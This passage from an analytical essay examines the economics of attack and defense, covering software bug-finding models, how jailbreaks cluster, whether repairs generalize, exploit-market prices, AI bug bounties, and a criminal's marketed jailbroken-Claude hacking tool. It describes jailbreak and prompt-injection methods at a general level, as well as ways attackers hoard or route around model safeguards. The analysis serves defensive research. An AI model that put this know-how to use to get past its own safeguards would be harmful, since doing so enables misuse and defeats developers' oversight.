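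Those last two figures are ten times too high for the rates in the example. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is 1%. The corrected numbers strengthen Anderson's argument, because Brian has hardly hindered Paddy despite putting in 10,000 times as much effort. Anderson concludes that even an attacker with modest resources can break anything large and complex.

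Fixing most flaws may not be enough to stop attackers. Suppose defenders have fixed a random 99% of a set of equally findable flaws, and attackers independently find 100 flaws from the same set. The chance that all 100 are already fixed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is still open.

But closing the last few percent of bugs can take relatively little extra testing. If Brian tests at random, he needs about 4.6 billion hours to close 99% of the bugs and 6.9 billion to close 99.9%. That 50% increase in testing makes open bugs ten times rarer, so Paddy needs ten times as long to find one. However, at 10 million hours a year, Brian would need 460 years to reach 99%.

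### Offense first, defense later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) put both situations into one model, using a contest success function that gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They then examine how that success changes as both investments grow.

For software, they measure success by the number of zero days, which are flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one, then

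expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share of flaws the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to a system with 1,000 flaws when both sides invest equally. It also gives the implied offense-defense slope, D/(N − D).

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
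| 100 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 250 | 1 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 990 | 9.9 | 99 |

When the attacker and defender both invest little, they mostly find different flaws, so increasing investment on both sides gives the attacker more zero days. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further increases help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive (OD) scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its front line until it is large enough to cover the whole line.

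Anderson's Brian, who has found 1% of the bugs, is near the top of the table. The slopes below 1 that Howe and colleagues measured could have a similar explanation. If so, enough adversarial training would raise the slope above 1.

*AI Safety Paradox* makes the related, optimistic argument that a defender with a fixed budget can cover more routes of attack as each defense gets cheaper, until it has covered them all. Cheaper AI also helps attackers search, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model that no longer matters once the defender has found every route.

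Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort. They report that the pattern still holds if the two sides find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, or if returns diminish. Overlap helps the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may produce more of it than human testers do. This seems plausible for language models, since Yuan and colleagues' automated search kept returning to the same few techniques. A developer that runs such a search first may find much of what an attacker's search would find. It may still miss attacks that a human expert would try, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

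The pattern also requires that a defender who spends enough can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through. To stop them all, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Similarly, if a filter stops each jailbreak attempt with the same 99.9% probability, twice as many attempts produce twice as many successes.

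### Does the supply of flaws run out?

The most important assumption is that the number of flaws is finite. If both sides search in the same way and each fix removes only one flaw, the slope must then rise above 1 at some point. Otherwise, the effort needed to find the next flaw would never grow faster than the defender's total effort, and the defender would keep finding flaws forever.

A slope can stay below 1 only if there is an endless supply of increasingly hard-to-find flaws. For example, suppose that for every flaw of a given difficulty there are ten that are 100 times harder to find, and so on without end. After 100 times as much testing, the defender has cleared the easier flaws. Each remaining flaw is 100 times harder to find, but there are ten times as many, so finding any one of them takes only ten times as much effort, which gives a slope of 0.5.

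Researchers have looked for signs that ordinary software runs out of vulnerabilities as people find and patch them. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching them does little to improve the software. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over 7.5 years. It found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there from the start, and it found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports was falling. The decline began later and was slower than Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated.

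Later studies disagree about whether software runs out of vulnerabilities. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. *Software Security Economics* found that easily fixed vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out. Depletion probably happens in some well-maintained software, but it takes years.

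Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports on a model in which attackers and defenders found the same bugs 9% of the time in young software and 0.8% of the time in mature products. If the two sides found bugs independently, the 0.8% overlap would mean that defenders had found less than 1% of the bugs in mature products. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the same project, concludes that better discovery tools reduce attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than bounties for individual bugs.

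New flaws can keep the defender from ever catching up. Suppose g new flaws appear each month, and the defender finds and fixes each open flaw at a monthly rate d. About g/d flaws are open at any time, and an attacker who searches at a much lower rate a finds about ag/d of them a month. Doubling both a and d leaves that number unchanged, so the defender must increase d in proportion to a to hold it steady (a slope of 1), however much the two sides spend. Language models may be closer to this case than to a finished program, because developers replace them every few months and keep adding tools.

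### Jailbreaks as regions

Counting flaws works reasonably well for software bugs, which usually have a definite place in the code. Jailbreaks are harder to count, because many different prompts exploit the same weakness. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They measure how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks shares, as a fraction ρ of the techniques that either one uses, leaving out those common to all. For n equally strong jailbreaks with the same overlap between every pair, their formula gives an effective number of

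n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An attacker has more trouble finding a single cluster of ten similar jailbreaks than finding any one of ten scattered ones. Ten jailbreaks that overlap by half count as 1.8 independent ones, so the estimated cost of finding one is 5.5 times what it would be if they did not overlap.

Timm and colleagues' experts seem to have exploited the same clusters as random search, but more effectively. Across ten model-domain combinations for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The experts relied on a small set of effective techniques and left out many that contributed nothing.

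Han and Zhu, in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), mapped prompts by meaning and found that successful jailbreaks formed dense clusters. Even a failed prompt at the edge of a cluster had many successful neighbors. When their defense blocked the neighbors too, only a few isolated successes remained. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the map reduces the data to two dimensions with a method that can exaggerate clusters.

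Prompt injection may not consist of separate flaws that can be counted. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who found that models have no sharp boundary between the roles in a conversation, such as the user's instructions and text from a tool. The researchers expect defense to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. If small changes in wording can always make a model mistake one role's text for another's, a developer who patches individual injections will never fix them all.

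### Does one repair remove the relatives?

The defender benefits if one repair can clear a whole region of attacks. Anderson gave an early example in which half of the security-critical bugs are of one type and a new compiler might remove them all. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate how much testing this can save in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Suppose a system has 10,000 possible attacks in 100 regions of equal size, and a tester tries one attack at random in each round. Fixing everything takes about 98,000 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack found, but about 520 if each repair clears the whole region.

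Majumdar and Chavan also prove that repeated testing eventually secures any finite set of N attacks, provided that every open attack has at least a probability ε of discovery in each round and that repairs work and last. The developer can be 99% sure of having finished after

ln(100N) / ε

rounds. The number of attacks enters only through a logarithm, but ε usually falls as N grows. A developer that tests a random 10,000 of Timm and colleagues' 100 million variants in each round has an ε of 0.0001 and needs about 230,000 rounds. One-by-one repair is therefore hopeless at this scale, and the developer has to rely on repairs that generalize.

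The evidence that defenses work against attacks they weren't trained on is mixed. Training on GCG strings protected Howe and colleagues' classifiers against a different algorithm, but not against the same strings placed at the start of the text. GPT-6 Astra refused most jailbreak prompts from attackers outside its training. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that the ten universal jailbreaks experts had found for biology no longer worked, but that the newer model had about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four domains. xAI's changes seem to have protected biology while leaving the underlying techniques usable in other domains.

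Repairs also may not last, because further fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training, as Majumdar and Chavan point out. They suggest that developers test every update to a filter against a growing list of past attacks, along with harmless requests that it must still allow, but such a test covers only the cases it includes.

The set of possible attacks can also grow. A longer context window makes room for longer attacks, and a new tool increases the ways an injected instruction can do damage. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set keeps growing, a developer can eventually fix each attack and still have some unfixed at every moment. The developer then remains vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one attack that currently works.

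### The rarity argument

Jan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues more pessimistically that "exponentially better defenses only require linearly better offense." The developer has to prepare for every attack, while the attacker can study the finished defense and needs only one attack that works. Jan cites a paper from Redwood, an AI safety lab, in which each tenfold drop in the frequency of random jailbreaks added only a constant amount to the time contractors needed to find one. If that constant were an hour, making jailbreaks a million times rarer would add six hours to an attacker's search.

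Making successful attacks rarer can add little work for an attacker when failed attempts reveal how close the attacker is. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but if it clicks at each correct digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. Each extra digit makes the right combination ten times rarer but adds at most ten tries. Gradients, visible reasoning and classifier scores can give attackers similar feedback.

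The claim that attackers need only logarithmically more effort as defenses get stronger fails when attackers get no feedback. An attacker who keeps resending a request needs ten times as many tries if success becomes ten times rarer. In Biroli's model of such attacks, the height of the barrier an attacker can overcome grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, so a linear improvement in defense requires exponentially more tries. Another commenter objected that if a tank's armor became about 1,000 times stronger, an attacker would look for an easier way to disable the tank, but would still need far more than a logarithmic increase in effort. Jan agreed that the rule does not hold in every case.

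The argument also leaves out how much effort the defense takes. In Anderson's example, Brian needs the same 2.3 billion hours of testing for each tenfold reduction in open bugs. If the attacker's effort also rose by a constant amount with each reduction, both sides' effort would grow linearly and the slope would approach 1. But if each tenfold reduction took twice as much defense compute as the one before, the slope would fall toward zero. We therefore can't tell which side gains when both double their resources just from how slowly the attacker's effort grows with rarity.

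### Raising costs without removing flaws

A defender can also make flaws harder or less rewarding to exploit without removing them. *The worst truism in information security* criticizes the idea that the defender's job is to leave no vulnerabilities. Sandboxing, for example, may force an attacker to combine several flaws, and a quick response to incidents limits how long a successful attacker can stay.

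The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker needs only one path to succeed, but every step on that path has to work. Suppose there are 100 independent paths of three steps each, and each step has a 20% chance of success. Each path then has a 0.8% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 55%. If the defender halves the chance of success at each step, the chance of a breach falls to about 10%, even though all 100 paths still exist.

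Language-model developers have achieved something similar. UK AISI found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, but Davies reported that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. *TRACE* (2026) proposes measuring such differences by dividing the attacker's average effort per request by the attack success rate, which gives the effort per successful jailbreak, and then dividing the result by the same figure for the undefended model. If a defense raises the average effort from 10 queries to 30 and cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, the effort per success rises from 20 queries to 300, and the defense scores 15.

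Lowering the success rate of attacks may not deter attackers if each attempt costs almost nothing. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) reaches this conclusion from a game in which each player can either cooperate or attack. For example, a 0.1% chance of gaining $100 is worth 10 cents, so an attack that costs one cent is still profitable, unless every failed attempt also leads to a ban that costs the attacker $1. The paper recommends penalties that apply whether or not an attack succeeds.

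### How much a defender should spend

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, the best-known treatment of security spending, describes a firm that faces a fixed threat. The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, the model shows that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss.

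The usual limit is 37%, and a simple case shows where it comes from. Let E be the expected loss without any protection, and suppose that spending z reduces it to E × e^(−z/k), where a smaller k means more effective protection. The total of spending and remaining loss is lowest at

z = k × ln(E/k)

provided that k is less than E. As a share of E, this is never more than 1/e, or 37%.

| k, if E is $10 million | Best spending | Remaining expected loss |
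|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| $10 million or more | nothing | $10 million |

A firm spends the most on protection when that protection is moderately effective. If protection works very well, the firm needs only a little, and if it works badly, the firm is better off accepting the risk.

The 37% limit depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the last. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) notes that Jan Willemson challenged the figure. The limit fails if, for example, a $9 million system would eliminate a $10 million expected loss and anything cheaper would achieve nothing. The firm should then spend 90% of the expected loss. Defenses against universal jailbreaks may have a similar threshold, because blocking nine out of ten jailbreaks does little good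 if attackers can all share the tenth.

A bigger problem for AI misuse is that the developer may bear only a small part of the harm. If an attack has an expected cost of $100 million and the developer bears $1 million of it, the 37% rule justifies spending of at most $370,000 by the developer, but up to $37 million by society as a whole. Anderson describes how liability affected fraud at cash machines. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a transaction was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

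### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb's model treats the threat as fixed, but real attackers can give up or try harder. In Majumdar and Chavan's economic model, the defender first chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The defender finds a flaw at a rate m. If the attacker finds it first, it can use the flaw until the defender repairs it, which happens at a rate μ. Let v be the attacker's gain per unit of time, r its rate of discovery per unit of effort and c the cost of that effort. The attacker has no reason to search when

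m × μ ≥ vr/c

The defender can therefore deter attacks by finding flaws sooner, repairing them faster, or both. If AI made the attacker's search 100 times cheaper, the right side would rise 100-fold, and the defender could restore deterrence by working ten times as fast at both tasks. When the defender has to raise both rates far above their starting levels, the minimum cost of deterrence grows only as the square root of vr/c. This is encouraging for defenders, but the model assumes that each increase in speed costs the same as the last, and discovery becomes more expensive if the remaining flaws are harder to find.

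Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In one numerical example from Majumdar and Chavan, the attacker's search costs an eighth of its baseline value, and the defender does best to spend all its extra money on faster repair and tolerate some attacks. Compared with a defender that can invest only in discovery, this cuts the expected duration of compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's arbitrary units. They chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data.

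Patching jailbreaks quickly helps most when harm builds up over time, as when a criminal uses a jailbroken model every day. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon gets the whole benefit at once, so a patch the next morning comes too late.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker who has found a jailbreak can also wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may save theirs for more capable models. In its model, the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by its initial amount every τ months, the time it takes for model capabilities to double. The expected value of waiting t months, relative to using the jailbreak today, is

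U(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

and the best time to wait is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. An attacker should then hold a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months for about 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is less than three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

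If attackers save jailbreaks in this way, developers may overestimate their defenses because they have not yet seen the strongest attacks. Faster patching would make saving jailbreaks less attractive and lead attackers to use them on weaker models. The formula leaves out the risk that using a jailbreak exposes it, which gives attackers another reason to wait. The essay discusses this risk separately. The formula also assumes that the attacker does not urgently need money and cannot sell the jailbreak. A buyer who needs it now might pay more than the attacker expects to gain by keeping it.

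## What prices for exploits and jailbreaks reveal

The prices at which attacks sell give outsiders a rough idea of how hard a system is to break, because in a busy, open market the price would roughly follow the cost of the search. Suppose a team spends $200,000 on average, including failed searches, to produce one exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw). Few teams would keep searching if exploits sold for $100,000. If exploits sold for $1 million, more teams would start searching, and competition should push the price down toward the cost.

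The exploit market is secretive and has few buyers, so prices depend heavily on factors other than production cost. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) list five in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*: the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, the buyer's need for exclusive use, legal risk, and the available alternatives. They argue that production cost limits the supply of exploits but does not set the price by itself.

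According to TechRadar, Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain, a set of exploits that together take over a device. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that resells exploits to institutional clients, offers $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain. The technical work is much the same for either buyer, but Crowdfense pays six times as much because its clients want to use the flaws while they are still secret, whereas Google will fix them.

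A low price can mean that a system is easy to break or that few people want to break it. Crowdfense offers only $300,000 for a Firefox exploit chain, probably in part because Firefox has far fewer users than Chrome. It offers $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, even though attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of organizations. Lack of demand can't explain that price, so such exploits are probably fairly easy to produce.

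The expected lifetime of an attack also affects its price. If an attack earns its owner $10,000 a day, it brings in $7.3 million over two years but only $140,000 over two weeks. Two attacks that are equally hard to find could therefore differ 50-fold in price.

### Advertised prices for phone exploits

In 2015, Zerodium, which bought exploits and resold them to governments, became one of the first companies to publish a price list. The table gives the highest advertised prices for exploits that take over a phone. From 2019 on, most of the top offers were for "zero-click" chains, which work without any action by the phone's owner.

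| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | – |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | – |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | $20 million | $20 million |
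| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

Excluding the two $20 million offers, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose sevenfold between 2015 and 2024, or about 24% a year. Some of this increase comes from comparing different buyers, since Crowdfense already offered 50% more than Zerodium in 2019. Crowdfense's price rose about 18% a year between 2019 and 2024, without adjusting for inflation.

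*New zero-day startup offers $20 million* attributes the recent price increases to higher demand and better security in phones and software. An article quoted in Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* gives the same two reasons for Zerodium's 2019 increases. The price lists don't show how much each contributed. When Zerodium's Android price passed its iPhone price, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security was improving faster. A larger supply of iPhone exploits could also have produced the gap.

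The $20 million offers are little evidence of how hard phones are to hack. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single announcement, SecurityWeek reported, and phones can't have become 100 times harder to hack overnight. The company cited high demand. CPO Magazine notes that Operation Zero may never have intended to pay that much, or that the Russian government may have been willing to overpay.

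Legal risk can also raise the price a buyer has to offer. In February 2026, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions, a newer broker with operations in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, according to Dallas Express. A seller who deals with either company now risks much more than one who reports a flaw to Google.

### What buyers actually paid

Exploits can sell for far less than advertised prices, as one criminal case shows. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury identified as Operation Zero, according to MeriTalk. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, while a prosecutor said the tools sold for up to $4 million. These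 figures imply an average price of $162,500 to $500,000 per component.

The components may not have been complete phone exploits, so they aren't directly comparable with the $20 million offer. The contracts also included later payments for support, so part of the money was for keeping the tools working. Because Williams stole the components, his price doesn't indicate their development cost. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, or about $4.4 million per component, which may be closer to the value of exclusive control.

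In one rare series of older sales, the seller, buyer and target were the same. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation from court records, leaks and news reports, lists three Adobe Flash exploits that a Russian researcher sold to the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team between 2013 and 2015. The prices were $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, all without exclusive rights. Hacking Team paid for at least two of the exploits in monthly installments, presumably so that it could stop paying if Adobe fixed the flaw.

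Asking prices on criminal forums are even weaker evidence than brokers' offers. In April 2026, a seller advertised an iPhone exploit chain for $17,000 with exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 without, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense's top iPhone price is about 400 times the exclusive price, so the exploit probably didn't do what the advertisement claimed. The security company Kaspersky counted 547 exploit listings between January 2023 and September 2024, with those for running code remotely costing $100,000 on average. But EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* warns that scams are common and it is hard to confirm whether the exploits work.

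### How AI has changed the price of bugs

The cost of finding some flaws has fallen quickly. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports a test of seven publicly available AI models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in their training data. An earlier model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another found it in 13 minutes for about $4 in September.

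Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and its researchers already knew that the flaw existed. Pesoli and colleagues caution against treating such tests as a measure of discovery, because an attacker searching for an unknown flaw must also pay for the searches that find nothing. They give a more realistic cost in their analysis of a campaign with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, in which about 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the upper limit on the cost per finding is between $417 and $833, excluding the cost of checking whether each finding was a real and serious flaw.

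Turning a flaw into a useful attack costs more. Another Anthropic model produced two crude browser exploits for about $4,000, but only in a test environment with some security features removed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking tools, later used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain from three flaws in six days. The chain could run code on Windows, and the article values it at $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws.

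In 2026, Google cut its bug bounties for Chrome and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million to focus on serious flaws that AI tools have trouble finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. This is the clearest sign that AI has lowered the price of ordinary bugs. But Google sets these rewards itself, so they also reflect which reports it wants and how many it can handle.

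Brokers' prices for phone exploits have not fallen similarly. ForkLog and TrendAI report that Crowdfense's prices were the same in 2026 as in 2024. TrendAI collected its figures early in 2026, before the drop in cost that Xint measured, so its figures may not yet reflect the newest language models. Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified bug reports to become cheaper while reliable exploit chains remain expensive.

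Faster bug finding could raise or lower the price of exploits that still work. Monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), and each disclosure can lead to a patch that makes a secret exploit useless. Brokers would then have fewer working exploits to sell, which could push prices up. But buyers would also expect any new exploit to stop working sooner, which should make them pay less.

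### Prizes for breaking language models

AI developers also offer outsiders money for attacks. Nobody found a full universal jailbreak in Anthropic's bounty program for its prototype classifiers, so the unclaimed prize can't serve as a market price.

Gray Swan's contest in October 2026 offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. The total doesn't give a price per attack. Divided equally, it would pay $3,000 per attack if 100 succeeded and $300 if 1,000 did. A contest that pays its best participants regardless of what they achieve would also pay the same total whether the models were weak or strong.

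Prizes also have to attract people with the right skills. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If prizes rise, part of the increase may reflect this shortage of testers. The shortage would still raise the cost of a search for any attacker who hires from the same group.

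### A $4 key to Claude

Prices on the illicit market are very different. On March 31, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal using the name Trim posted a tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. By June 21, Trim was marketing an automated hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Trim said the tool's Claude access came from a Telegram reseller who charged $4 for a key.

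The $4 paid for access to Claude, not for the jailbreak, which Trim had already given away in the tutorial. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and planned to charge later, but Mascellino reports neither a price nor a completed sale. The case shows that someone saw a business in jailbroken access, but not what customers would pay.

The key's low price matters more for account bans. An attacker whose search required 2,000 replacement accounts would pay only $8,000 for them at $4 each, if the reseller had that many and each lasted long enough to be useful. Bans would cost the attacker more if developers could also shut down the resellers.

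Trim's tutorial recommended switching to other companies' models when Claude refused. These alternatives limit what a Claude jailbreak can sell for. If a less protected model does the job almost as well, customers will pay only for Claude's extra ability, however hard Claude is to break.

### Lifetime and repair

Exploits and jailbreaks also differ in how long they last and how developers fix them.

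| | Zero-click phone exploit | Universal jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Price or cost | $5 million to $7 million (top advertised prices) | $24 to more than $14,000 (estimated search cost) |
| Lifetime | Can be years | Uncertain; some fail on the next model |
| Repair | The developer writes a patch and owners install it | The developer updates the model or filter for everyone |

The first row compares a price with a cost, so it can't show how much harder phones are to break. The jailbreak estimates come from FAR.AI's leaderboard, and the highest applies to models for which the search found no universal jailbreak. Buyers also get different things. A phone exploit gives a spy agency access to a particular person's messages, whereas a jailbreak gives access to knowledge or labor that the user might get elsewhere.

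A software exploit can remain useful even after a patch exists. Ivanti, which makes equipment for remote access to company networks, patched a serious flaw on February 11, 2025. TrendAI reports that a hacking group began exploiting it about a month later against customers who had not installed the patch. According to Trend Micro, an exploit's price still falls drastically once a patch is available, because fewer and fewer targets remain vulnerable.

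The developer of a hosted model can patch a jailbreak without waiting for users to install anything. But Trim was still selling a tool based on the March techniques almost three months after posting them, so even a published jailbreak may last for months. This is weak evidence, because nobody has shown how well the tool worked by then. If most jailbreaks last only weeks or months, they would sell for much less than phone exploits even if both were equally hard to find.

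### From a prize to a search cost

A prize can put a bound on the cost of a search if the searchers care only about money. Let V be the prize, C the expected cost of searching for it and q the searcher's estimate of the chance of winning. The search is worth starting only if

C < q × V

If someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of winning a $250,000 prize decides to search for an exploit, they must expect the search to cost less than $125,000. This upper bound depends on the searcher's own estimate of their chances, and it fails if they also want publicity. A company such as XBOW might spend more than the prize because a successful Chrome attack is good advertising.

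An unclaimed prize can put a lower bound on the cost of finding an attack. Apple offers $1 million for broad unauthorized access to iCloud accounts and says that nobody has demonstrated such an attack. If a skilled team with a 50% chance of winning decides not to try, it must expect the search to cost more than $500,000. But the prize could be unclaimed because a team found an attack and sold it to a broker for more. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence of a high search cost when another buyer would pay several times as much.

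The hours people spent searching for a jailbreak can give a better lower bound on its cost than the prize offered. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. If successes occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in that time is e^(−1,736r). This chance is at least 5% only if r is at most about 3/1,736, so a success takes at least about 580 hours on average. At an assumed $100 an hour, the lower bound on the average search cost is about $58,000.

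This bound assumes that all testers are equally productive per hour. The best attackers may be far faster than the average participant, as UK AISI's experts were with GPT-5.6, although they had inside information. The $58,000 figure is therefore a bound for people like those in Anthropic's tests, and a government or a skilled criminal group might pay much less.

### Whether the prices show a trend

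Advertised prices for phone exploits rose between 2015 and 2024, but the data don't show how much of the increase came from better defenses. The few documented sales cover different products and terms, so they can't show whether sale prices rose at the same rate. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made ordinary bugs cheaper, but its effect on complete exploit chains is still unclear.

The jailbreak figures don't support any claim about a trend, because Anthropic's program, Gray Swan's contest and Trim's tool involved different targets, tasks and forms of payment. To measure one, a developer would have to offer the same prize for the same task on each new model, and publish the payouts, the number of serious participants and the hours they spent. If it also published its defense spending, outsiders could estimate an offense-defense slope in dollars.
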